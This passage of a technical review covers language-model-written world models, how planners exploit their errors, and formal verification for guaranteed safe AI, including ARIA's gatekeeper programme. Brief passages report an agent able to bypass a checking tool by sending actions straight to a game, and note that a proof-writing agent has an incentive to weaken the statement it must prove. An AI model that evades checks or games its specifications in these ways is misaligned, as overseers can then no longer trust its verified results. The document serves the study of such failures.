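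Larger language models did no better with the recordings, because random actions rarely led to the situations that reveal one of the rules. In a related test with 108 candidate rules, an algorithm that chose its own experiments found the right one after 11.2 steps on average. Random actions took 14.7 steps and never identified two of the five hidden rules. VisualPatchWorld's short experiments help in the same way.

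### Code for the state, video for the picture

*Code World Model*, from August 2026, uses a program to store the state of a world and a video model to draw it. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes and revises the world's rules. The program updates positions, health and relationships many times a second without calling the agent. If a sword reaches 1.5 metres and the opponent is two metres away, the program records a miss. If a player assassinates the ruler of a city, the agent can add rules for patrols and succession, which keep running while the player is elsewhere.

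The program then has to specify what the video model should draw. The researchers found that text didn't control movement precisely enough, even in recent video models. Their program therefore draws a rough video, which they call a proxy, with simple shapes for people, trees and vehicles, at a quarter of the final width and height. The video model, MiniMax-H3, receives the proxy and a written description and fills in the appearance and finer motion. The researchers adapted it with about 5.6 hours of recorded gameplay, for which they could generate matching proxies automatically.

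One can inspect the rules, the state and every shape in the proxy, but not how the video model turns them into pictures. The final video could show a sword touching an opponent when the program has recorded a miss. The program would still determine what happens next, so the error wouldn't change its state, but it would mislead a person or robot relying on the video.

The evidence for this design consists of example videos rather than measurements. The system doesn't run in real time, and each call to the video model produces about five seconds of video. For longer videos, the researchers chain overlapping clips, each adding less than four seconds. The agent started from existing game code for controls and collisions because it couldn't reliably write complex game mechanics from scratch.

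### Programs that train a network

Schwoebel and colleagues use programs to generate training data. One of their templates generates imaginary medical specialties. For each case, the program draws a disease and then symptoms that the disease can cause. It labels the case with the disease it drew, so the label is correct even if the symptoms are ambiguous. A language model trains on these cases and then diagnoses patients in specialties it hasn't seen, given a description of the diseases in its prompt.

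Training on 60 specialties raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 20 new ones from 37% to 66%. Choosing only by how common each disease is would give 34%, and applying the rules correctly would give 86%. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 81%, a difference within the margin of error.

The researchers also tested whether the labels had to be right or whether practice alone was enough. On a harder set of specialties, accuracy was 35% with correct labels and fell steadily to 19% as more labels were replaced with plausible wrong diagnoses. A second test used puzzles written by people, where the model must find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. After training on 128 rules, the model solved 40% of the puzzles based on new rules, compared with 6% after training on random answers.

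A person can read the programs that generated the data and reproduce every label, but the trained network is as hard to inspect as any other neural network, and nothing guarantees that it follows the programs' rules. The labels can also be wrong if the program that produced them is wrong. Before accepting a program written by a language model, the system checks that it runs and meets conditions such as never letting a quantity fall below zero. When a model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed these checks, but none got every case right.

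The method didn't work on images. In one set of puzzles, the system had to find the concept that distinguishes two groups of photographs. Accuracy was 46% before training, 48% after training and 52% after training on wrong labels, all close to chance. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the approach suits worlds whose state someone can write down, and leave pixel-based worlds to learned models.

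## A program that passes its tests and still loses

Most of the systems above accept a program if it reproduces a set of recorded transitions. The recordings often come from random play, but the planner that uses the program tries to play well, so it can reach different situations. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Javier Aguilar Martín, July 2026) measures how much this difference can hurt the planner's play. The paper uses games with known rules, so it can check a generated program both on the test games and in the positions the planner visits.

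### Small games with complete rules

In the first experiments, programs that passed their tests were almost as accurate in the positions the planner visited as in the test games. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 nano each wrote five programs for each of three games: tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, the small chess game from the DeepMind study, and Trike, in which two players move a shared pawn until it cannot move. A program passed if it agreed with the true rules on every step of 40 random games, and 23 of the 30 programs did. The programs that passed were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate in the planner's positions than in the test games, and for tic-tac-toe and Trike the difference never exceeded 0.1 points. Aguilar Martín also checked a program for ordinary tic-tac-toe in every reachable position and found no error that could affect a planner.

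Five of the seven failures were GPT-5 nano's chess programs, and the test rejected all of them. When a small game has complete written rules, a program that is right in 40 random games seems unlikely to be wrong elsewhere.

### A rule that random games rarely reach

For the test to miss a missing rule that still makes the program lose, the rule has to be rare in random play but important in good play. Such rules were hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four and one in the chess game. The ones that mattered to a good player also decided at least 12% of random games, because random players reach by chance whatever a good player can force.

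The chess game offered a way around this because games between good players last longer. In one measurement, 43% of games between planners reached the limit of 100 moves, compared with 3% of random games. A game that reaches the limit is normally a draw, but under the added rule, the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still on the board. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%.

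The study says the rule decides about half the games between competent players. That looks too high, since only 43% of those games reached the limit in the first measurement and 28% in a later one. Even a quarter would be ten times the rate in random play.

In the first experiment, the planner used a hand-written program with the original rules. It expected a draw at move 100, so it had no reason to avoid being a piece behind as the limit approached. In the second, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules and 20 from the complete ones. The opponent was always the same planner with the true rules, and a draw counts as half a win:

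| Planner's world model | Passed the test | Games | Win rate | Loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 2,400 | 0.495 | – |
| Hand-written, without the added rule | – | 2,400 | 0.404 | 0.091 |
| Generated from incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 1,080 | 0.345 | 0.154 |
| Generated from complete rules | 20 of 20 | 2,400 | 0.471 | 0.024 |

The loss from the hand-written program has a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117. It ranged from zero in two of the 20 batches of games to 0.19 in another. A program without the rule agreed with the true game in at least 98% of the positions that its planner visited, but the few positions it got wrong decided who won. Dainese and colleagues noticed a similar effect when their programs mispredicted the ends of episodes.

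Whether a program with incomplete rules passed depended mostly on luck. In ten of the 20 samples, none of the 40 random games ended by the added rule, and nine of those ten programs passed, while the tenth had a different error. In the other ten samples, at least one game contradicted the program, and none of those programs passed, though some scored as high as 0.999. The programs that passed lost more than the hand-written program, probably because they had other faults. Even the programs with complete rules lost slightly more than they should have.

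### How likely a test is to miss a rule

Let r be the share of random games in which a rule shows its effect. One random game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. A program that lacks the rule but is otherwise correct passes the test only in that case. Multiplying by the play cost, which is the win rate lost by using such a program, gives

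expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

With r = 0.0253 and 40 games, the test misses the rule with probability 0.36, so the expected harm is 0.36 × 0.091, or 0.033. With 200 games, the expected harm falls to about 0.0005.

Changing the move limit makes the rule more or less common in random play. The table uses the measured values of r and assumes that the play cost stays at 0.091:

| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected harm | Games needed to cut that chance to 1% |
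|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 41 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 80 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.033 | 180 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.058 | 406 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.070 | 686 |

A constant play cost is an approximation, but Aguilar Martín found some support for it. When the move limit rose from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of games between planners that did so stayed between 18% and 28%. The play cost cannot exceed the probability that the planner's search ever consults the program about the missing rule. Until that happens, the faulty program and the true rules give the same answers, so the planner makes the same moves with either.

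Only new games count towards N. Many systems test each repaired program on the same recordings, which adds nothing to N. Drawing a new batch after each repair helps, but if the process stops at the first pass, each new batch gives a program without the rule another chance to pass. A batch of 120 games misses the rule with probability 0.046, and the chance that at least one of seven batches misses it is 0.28. When the study drew new batches this way, six of 20 programs from GPT-5.4 mini passed without the rule.

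The law does not account for errors in which a language model is given examples that show the rule but still leaves it out of the program. A strict test would reject that program. But some systems use the best program they have even if it failed some tests, as the DeepMind study did for gin rummy, so the missing rule can still do harm after a test has caught it.

### Why extra examples did not repair the program

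If no recorded game shows a rule in use, a program with the rule and one without it give identical outputs on every recorded step, so no score based on those outputs can favour the correct program. Any learner can then get the rule only from the written description or prior knowledge.

The models in the study also failed to learn the rule when the recordings showed it. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini 54 real transitions in which the rule affected the result, with up to 12 rounds of repair. Both programs still lacked the rule and scored 0.959. Using 120 invented positions that could not arise in real play reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4's program to 0.004. When the written rules were complete, the program was correct at the first attempt.

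In a larger experiment of 120 runs, with up to 200 games per batch, no program learned the rule. But the prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, all from long before move 100, and the error messages left out the correct result. The author fixed this flaw in twelve further runs, where the error messages gave both the expected and the predicted result. These runs are much better evidence about the models than the original 120. None of their programs learned the rule either, though nine got everything else right.

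The examples also contradicted the description, because under the original rules a game that reaches the limit is a draw. In a small check, Claude Sonnet identified the conflicting positions but kept the draw because it "already matched the specification". The programs from both Claude runs and all three Qwen3-Coder-30B runs omitted the rule. The main finding still covers only two GPT-5.x models and one rule, which stronger models may well infer.

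Even the same GPT-5.4 models can infer some missing rules. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, tested them on a simulated cart whose description left out a wall. If the recordings included a collision, the model usually wrote the exact rule:

```python
if x2 >= 8.0: return [8.0, 0.0]
```

The cart stops at position 8 with zero speed. Across this task and a pendulum with a hard stop, 105 of 111 programs recovered the missing rule exactly. But when the obstacle was a patch in two dimensions, none of 156 did. GPT-5.4 worked out the radius in all 20 attempts when it was told that the patch was a circle and where its centre was. It failed in all 20 when it was told only that the patch was a circle, although a standard circle-fitting method succeeded on 12 of the same samples. The study didn't test whether the model would do better with a fitting tool.

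### Beacon

In games with hidden information, a second program, the inference function, can also be wrong. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show how badly a test of this function can fail.

Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns, and a player of type t who has made k safe moves must next play

(k + t) mod 2

Type 0 must therefore play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while type 1 must play 1, 0, 1, 0. Any other move loses at once. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's type, and a player who guesses right wins if the other guesses wrong. The guess should be easy because a player's first move reveals their type, so two competent players both guess right and draw.

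The faulty inference function is correct until the final round, when it returns the opposite type. Two random players reach that round only if they make 16 correct moves in a row, which happens once in 65,536 games. A test of 2,000 random games therefore has a 97% chance of never reaching it. In the test that was run, the faulty function made no mistakes in 8,156 checks. A planner using it then lost all 1,200 games, while a planner using the correct function drew all 1,200.

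Beacon is an artificial game, and a person wrote the faulty function, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is. Beacon relies on good players reaching situations that random players don't. In poker, random players reach nearly every situation that good players do, because good players fold weak hands early. In Leduc poker, every situation that the planner met in 200 games had also come up in random play. The planner met new situations only when the study allowed six raises per round, and these accounted for 1.3% of its decisions.

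A test of transitions alone can't find errors in an inference function, because it never runs that function. The study showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the description didn't say which square was hidden, the generated program predicted every transition correctly, but its observation function was right only 2% of the time and its inference function 18%.

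### What a perfect score guarantees

A perfect score does limit how often random play can reach an error. Let μ be the probability that one random game reaches a situation where the program is wrong. The probability that N games all avoid such situations is (1 − μ)^N, which is at most e^(−μN). If μ were larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability would be below δ. One can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that a program with a perfect score has

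μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

With 2,000 games and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.0/2,000, or 0.15%. It doesn't depend on the size of the game.

The program must be final before anyone draws the test games. If a language model used the same games to write or repair the program, the formula needs an extra term that grows with the program's length. For a program of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, the bound is then uninformative with fewer than about 7,000 test games. In practice, a separate test sample catches errors. Aguilar Martín retested 650 programs that had matched their own recordings perfectly, using 40 new runs for each, and 40 programs failed.

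The bound also applies only to the kind of play that produced the test games. Random games reach Beacon's error 0.0015% of the time, well within the bound, but competent games reach it every time. If each decision offers at most b actions, a random player picks any given action with probability at least 1/b, while a planner may always pick it. Over a game with d decisions, the planner can be up to b^d times as likely to reach the error. For Beacon that factor is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Multiplying the 0.15% bound by this factor gives about 98, and since a probability can't exceed 1, this places no limit on how often a planner reaches the error.

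Test games from a competent player give a useful bound for planning. If half of the 2,000 games come from such a player, the probability that this player reaches an error is at most 3.0/1,000, or 0.3%. A different competent player might still reach other situations.

### Planners that exploit errors

When an error in the program makes a bad plan look good, the planner runs into the error by choosing that plan, not by accident, as with the gripper in Six and colleagues' block task. In the cart task, a small reward lies to the left and a large one to the right, behind the wall. With a program that lacked the wall, the planner drove right, hit the wall and made the same plan again at every step. Its average score was 0.02 with the wall at position 8, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the true rules. In the same study, Aguilar Martín found that a planner using the cross-entropy method lost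 almost nothing, because its search rarely reached the reward that the program wrongly predicted. A weaker search can avoid such an error, but it can miss real rewards for the same reason.

Both of these studies are by one author, but other groups described the same problem in 2026. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that any model whose ranking differs from the true one reverses at least one pair. The proof assumes that the agent may choose its actions with any mix of probabilities and that neither ranking treats all ways of acting as equal. It doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner would find it.

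The paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without a large reversal. Let δ now be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any state and action, and let ε be the size of reversal one is willing to accept. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon, or roughly the number of future steps that count, is

H = ½ · (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. A deterministic program that gets even one transition wrong assigns probability 1 to something that never happens, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only two steps. The program may still plan well over a much longer horizon, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

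The experimental evidence comes mostly from neural predictors. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines a robot task in which the goal is to open a door and a lower cost is better. The model predicted a cost of 0.79 for one plan, but the door opened much less than predicted and the real cost was 1.67. The model predicted a higher cost, 1.01, for another plan, which succeeded with a real cost of 0.35. A block-pushing example in the same paper failed for a different reason: the model rated a working plan correctly, but the planner never sampled a plan that good.

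*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that choosing plans by a model's score worked better than chance on three of four tasks. The score was least reliable on the planner's final candidates, which the search had selected for their high scores. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats failed plans like inputs designed to fool a neural network. It cites earlier work by Boney and colleagues, in which more rounds of planning lowered the true return while the predicted return stayed high.

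More powerful search doesn't always make a planner overestimate its reward more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its reward by about two points, and combining gradients with sampling did not increase the error compared with sampling alone.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to whether a planner will fail. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) compared successful and failed plans in the block-pushing task PushT and found that their prediction errors largely overlapped. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the least accurate of three versions of a neural predictor performed best on long plans. That test covered only one task, and the versions also differed in how many past frames they used.

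A planner has no errors to exploit in a program that matches the true rules exactly. In a simulated software project, Schwoebel and colleagues found that planning with such a program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the rules themselves. Simple fixed responses scored 5.0. Planning with a language model's own predictions scored 0, although some of the model's replies were unreadable and counted as no change.

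### What the remedies need

The simplest remedy is to add competent play to the test. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules. The faulty function then made four mistakes in 8,190 checks and failed the test. One game was enough because competent players always reach the final round. In the chess game, if the rule decides a quarter of competent games, 11 such games give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. The test must also require a perfect score, because the program without the rule still scored 0.9996 after competent games were added to the chess recordings.

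Without a true simulator, these games could come from recordings of skilled players, but such recordings seldom include hidden information such as an opponent's cards. They also show the situations a good player reaches, which may differ from those a planner with a faulty program would reach. The expert demonstrations for the block task had this problem, since they never tested the edge where the generated programs went wrong.

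A second remedy is to search for a counterexample. The study's search explored Beacon's deepest positions first and found the error after 17 positions and 34 checks. The search was short because every wrong move in Beacon ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. If both moves were always safe, a full search to the same depth would cover 131,071 positions. The search also requires the true rules at every position, and a real environment usually can't be set to an arbitrary state. One substitute is to generate several programs, find situations where they disagree, and test those situations in the real environment. This won't reveal a rule that every program omits.

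Complete written rules worked best in the study. All 20 programs passed, and their loss in play was small. But someone has to know the rules, and a warehouse or a kitchen, unlike a board game, has no full list of them. A perfect score on random recordings can't show that a list is complete, since nine of the 20 programs written from the incomplete rules also scored perfectly.

When none of these is available, an agent can check its program while using it, as Zeng and colleagues' harness does when it cancels a plan after a wrong prediction. This check needs no simulator and tests exactly the situations the planner chooses. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar tool, but the agent could bypass the tool by sending actions directly to the game.

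Aguilar Martín handled such errors by having the planner stop simulating a plan once it reached a place where a prediction had already failed. With the cart and the pendulum, the planner stopped repeating its mistake after a single collision. With the two-dimensional patches, the method failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting. A neural predictor can also learn from its planner's failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot hand would pick up a cube even when the hand missed it. Retraining on real attempts, including the failures, raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

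All of these methods find an error only after the agent has acted on it. That does little harm in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent can restart a level. In the chess game, the first wrong prediction would appear at move 100, when the game is already lost.

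## What formal checking can establish about a generated program

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs that cover every situation a program allows, including those that never come up in test games. Their plan needs a world model that people can check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a three-part plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. For a warehouse robot, the specification might limit the probability of hitting a worker to one in a million per shift. The verifier would have to prove that the robot's control software stays within this limit in the modelled warehouse.

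The paper also ranks world models by how strong a guarantee they could support. A trained simulator that nobody can read ranks near the bottom. Probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, even if machine learning helped to write them. Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank near the top. A program written by a language model can reach the audited level, but only after experts have audited it.

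*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the plan is too ambitious. Structural engineers already model forces and estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges, but the plan adds a formal safety specification, from which its supporters hope to get very strong proofs. According to the essay, we can expect at most rough approximations that hold for short periods. Supporters reply that bridges designed with approximate models stand for a long time. They add that anyone can check a proof that a design follows the rules, so nobody has to rely on an expert's competence or honesty.

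The reply works best for systems like bridges, where engineers know the loads and materials well and can add a margin for whatever the model leaves out. Choosing a margin is much harder for an AI system that acts among people, some of whom may be looking for gaps in the model.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this plan. Its original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The programme cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway.

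The new director, Nora Ammann, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training models to verification tools, which it will first apply to cybersecurity.

### Three questions about one proof

Take the requirement that no action moves the robot from inside the locked room to the outside. A proof that the program meets this requirement is useful only with good answers to two further questions, and each of the three needs a different kind of evidence:

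- **Does the program meet its specification?** A computer can settle this by running all 24 combinations of state and action.
- **Does the program match the world?** If the real room has a window, the proof is still valid, but the robot can climb out. Only evidence from the room can show this.
- **Is the specification what people want?** The owner may be more worried about a burglar getting in, which the requirement doesn't mention. The computer has no way to know.

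### Checking every state

For a small game with known rules, a computer can also check whether the generated program matches the world, because the world is itself a program. It starts from the opening position, tries every legal move in both the generated program and the true rules, and compares the results. It adds each new position to a list and repeats the process for every position on the list until none are left. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* exhaustively checked tic-tac-toe and found agreement in all 5,478 reachable positions and on all 16,167 moves.

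Another game in the study has more than three million states, which is still manageable. If each state had ten legal moves and each move took 0.00005 seconds, the check would take about 25 minutes. But the number of states grows quickly with the size of the world. The locked room has three yes-or-no facts, which give eight states, while a world with 60 such facts can have more than a billion billion states. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, so a computer that checked a million per second would need about 52 days.

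In very small games, random tests can do the same job as formal checking. Kuhn poker, played with a jack, a queen and a king, has only 12 situations in which a player must make a decision, and even the rarest comes up on average once in 12 random games. After 100 random games, the chance of having missed at least one is about one in 2,000. One visit to each situation is enough to test a deterministic function. The study proves a general bound of this kind for inference functions, but the number of games it requires grows exponentially with the number of decisions in a game.

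Checking a generated program against a specification in every possible state doesn't require the environment's true rules, so it works for any world model with few enough states. Exhaustively comparing the program with the environment does require them, which rules it out for a setting like a warehouse, where no such rules exist to compare against.

### The greatest probability of a fall

When outcomes are random, a specification usually limits a probability. Consider a robot that carries a box along a corridor. It can be in one of three states: still in the corridor, finished with the delivery, or fallen over. At each step it can walk fast or slowly:

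| Action | Delivers | Falls | Stays in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Slow | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

This is a Markov decision process, a world model in which the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. PRISM is a tool for checking such models, and also the name of the language they are written in. As *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) explains, each command in the language has a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. With 0 for the corridor, 1 for delivered and 2 for fallen, the table becomes:

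```
[fast] s=0 -> 0.70:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2) + 0.20:(s'=0);
[slow] s=0 -> 0.15:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2) + 0.80:(s'=0);
```

Let x be the greatest probability of ever falling, over all the ways the robot could choose its actions. From the corridor, it satisfies

x = max(0.10 + 0.20x, 0.05 + 0.80x)

A model checker can solve this by starting with x = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The first three results, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.154, are the greatest probabilities of a fall within one, two and three steps, and the sequence approaches 0.25. Walking fast is riskier over a single step, but a robot that always walks slowly spends so long in the corridor that it falls with probability 0.25, compared with 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, for one that always walks fast.

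The model therefore meets the specification "the robot falls with probability at most 0.3", whatever the robot does. It doesn't meet a limit of 0.2 unless something restricts the robot's choices.

The result can also come with a certificate, which is much easier to check than to find. Here the certificate assigns the corridor the value 0.25, a delivery 0 and a fall 1. The average value after a fast step is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.15, and after a slow step it is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.25. Neither step raises the average above 0.25, and a fall has the value 1, so the probability of a fall can't exceed 0.25. Anyone can confirm this by checking the two sums, without trusting the software that found the values. Ammann hopes to use the same principle on systems too complex for people to find the values by hand. A neural network would learn the values, and a small trusted program would check them.

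If the agent is already known, the checker only needs to examine the actions that agent would take. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for agents that choose actions by querying a language model. The method starts from the initial state, queries the language model for an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm, another model checker, then computes the exact probability that the agent violates the specification. The agent must choose based only on the current state and always choose the same action in the same state, which is ensured by fixing the random seed. The size of the PRISM model limits the method.

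### How small errors add up

The figure of 0.25 is exact for the model, but the real robot may fall more often. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the real one. This means that the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most ε. Over H steps, the probability of any event then satisfies

|P(event in the world) − P(event in the model)| ≤ H·ε

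This follows from running the model and the world side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step they diverge with probability at most ε, so the probability that they have diverged after H steps is at most H·ε. If they haven't diverged, the event has happened in both or in neither.

Suppose a verifier proves that an accident has a probability of at most 0.001 over 100 steps, and the model's error is at most 0.0005 per step. The guarantee for the real world is then only

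0.001 + 100 × 0.0005 = 0.051

The proof guarantees a risk of no more than one in a thousand inside the model, but only about one in twenty outside it. The second figure is a worst case, and errors often do less harm, but the real risk can come close to it. If each step in the real corridor carries a one in 2,000 chance of an accident that the program leaves out, the chance of such an accident within 100 steps is about 4.9%.

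Showing that ε is small takes many trials. Even if the only possible error is one missing outcome, an engineer needs about 6,000 trials without that outcome to show with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 0.0005. To bring the guarantee down to 0.002, ε must be at most 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 trials. Those trials cover only one state and one action, but the bound assumes that ε holds everywhere the agent goes, including situations that random play rarely reaches.

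The model can instead express uncertainty by giving each probability as a range. Suppose a slow step ends in a fall with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, while the probability of staying in the corridor remains 0.80. The worst-case probability of eventually falling is then 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, instead of 0.25. This method gives a useful answer even when the number of steps is unlimited and H·ε is therefore infinite. Ammann lists moving from exact to imprecise probabilities among the programme's goals. The guarantee then depends on whether the true probability lies within the range, which is again a question about the world.

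### Language models that write input for model checkers

Code world models are mostly in Python, which PRISM and Storm can't read, so researchers have also asked language models to write directly in the languages of model checkers. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 peer-reviewed papers published up to April 2026, selected from 1,193 search results. Seven of them generated models for model checking. Newcomb and Ochoa found that language models generally get the syntax right but struggle to get the meaning right. The review leaves out preprints, so it misses some recent work.

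In one of the seven papers, Ramani and colleagues had language models translate written plans into formal models and requirements for NuSMV, a checker for systems without probabilities. GPT-5 did well at producing valid formal models, and GPT-4o did much worse. In another, Jha and colleagues had a language model write a C program, a formal model of it, and a map from parts of the program to parts of the formal model. A person can use the map to check whether the formal model describes the program.

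Only one of the 34 papers generated Markov decision processes. Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, start from a description in ordinary words, such as one of a driverless vehicle crossing a factory where people work. The system then works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a set of facts, actions and rewards in Prolog, a logic programming language.
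2. A human operator checks this text and corrects mistakes.
3. A program works out every state that the actions can lead to, and writes the result as a PRISM model.
4. Storm computes the best action for each state, and the robot follows the resulting table.

Storm's calculation in the last step is reliable, but its result depends on choices made in earlier steps. If an effect has a probability of 0.8 and could apply to either of two blocks, the third step gives each block 0.4, although a person might nearly always pick the closer one. If an effect would remove a fact that isn't there, the third step adds a transition in which nothing changes, so a mistake in the Prolog text could look like an action that sometimes has no effect.

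The language model writes part of the specification as well as the world model, because it sorts conditions into those the robot must never violate, such as not hitting a worker, and those that are merely desirable, such as finishing quickly. If it classed a safety condition as merely desirable, Storm would find the best plan for the wrong goal without reporting an error. The human operator is the main protection against this.

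The clearest error rates come from TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many processes run at once. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports results from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write TLA+ models of real software. The language models scored near 100% on syntax but only around 46% on conformance, meaning agreement with the software's actual code.

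The database etcd uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. When asked to describe etcd's version of Raft, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, stored votes in a set instead of a map. If server A votes for B and then switches to C, the real code overwrites the first vote, but the set keeps both, so the model can count a vote that A has withdrawn.

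These results are relevant to code world models, because a TLA+ model of etcd is also a program that predicts how another system will behave. They also show how prior knowledge can mislead a language model. A model trained on text about Raft, Sokoban or gravity can correctly describe the textbook version when the system it is supposed to model is different.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

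Language models have done far better at proving properties of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the formal methods company Theorem, also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

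Nobody could read all these proofs. The headline of Smith's article gives 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. A small program checks each step, so people only need to read the statements that the proofs establish and the assumptions behind them. A security property covers less than full correctness, since a program that never writes outside its own memory can still return the wrong answer.

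The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. As Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, such proofs, unlike proofs about source code, don't depend on the compiler having translated the program correctly. Leip's team, from the companies Zellic and V12, produced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a widely used family of processors whose instructions are difficult to model. They believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

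A library therefore gives the verifier an exact object to check, because the file in the proof is the file that runs, and the processor's manual specifies what each instruction does. A world model of a kitchen is also a file, and a verifier can prove things about it just as rigorously. But the robot acts in the kitchen itself, and there is no complete description of the kitchen to put in the theorem.

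Some worlds fall in between. Etcd is a real system with exact source code, and a board game has official rules, so a verifier can in principle prove that a world model agrees with either one. Having exact source code also let researchers measure how often the models agreed with such code, which was only 46% of the time. ARIA's move from physical systems towards cybersecurity brings its programme closer to such worlds, although ARIA's stated reasons are the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback in information technology.

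Even a proof about a program leaves some assumptions unchecked. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a version of zlib, a data compression library, that its developers had proved correct in Lean. In the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code itself, but they found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no one had written a specification against. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which every proof had assumed to be correct.

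This is an excellent result for the verified code, and it shows that the remaining errors in a world model would be in unstated requirements and unproved assumptions. Those assumptions include everything the model encodes about the world.

### A true theorem about the wrong thing

An error in a specification can also make a proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues that tests how faithfully language models translate mathematics into Lean. The model had to translate a deliberately false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). Its translation required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the translation even though the original statement is false.

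A world model can also meet a requirement trivially. Suppose a language model writes a version of the locked room in which the robot can't move at all. The program meets the requirement that the robot never leaves while the door is locked, but only because the robot can never leave. Checking whether any sequence of actions gets the robot outside would expose the problem. WorldCoder's rule that some plan must reach the goal also excludes such programs, though the rule is meant for exploration.

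Tolmach and Klaus cite two measurements of how common unfaithful specifications are. An agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean got 89.5% of its statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, specifications written by language models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other language models judging these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

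Neither study is about world models, so their rates may not carry over. A safety specification for a robot may be shorter than a graduate-level theorem, but it has to capture what people mean by "harm", and there is no original statement to compare it with. An agent that gets credit for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of fixing the program.

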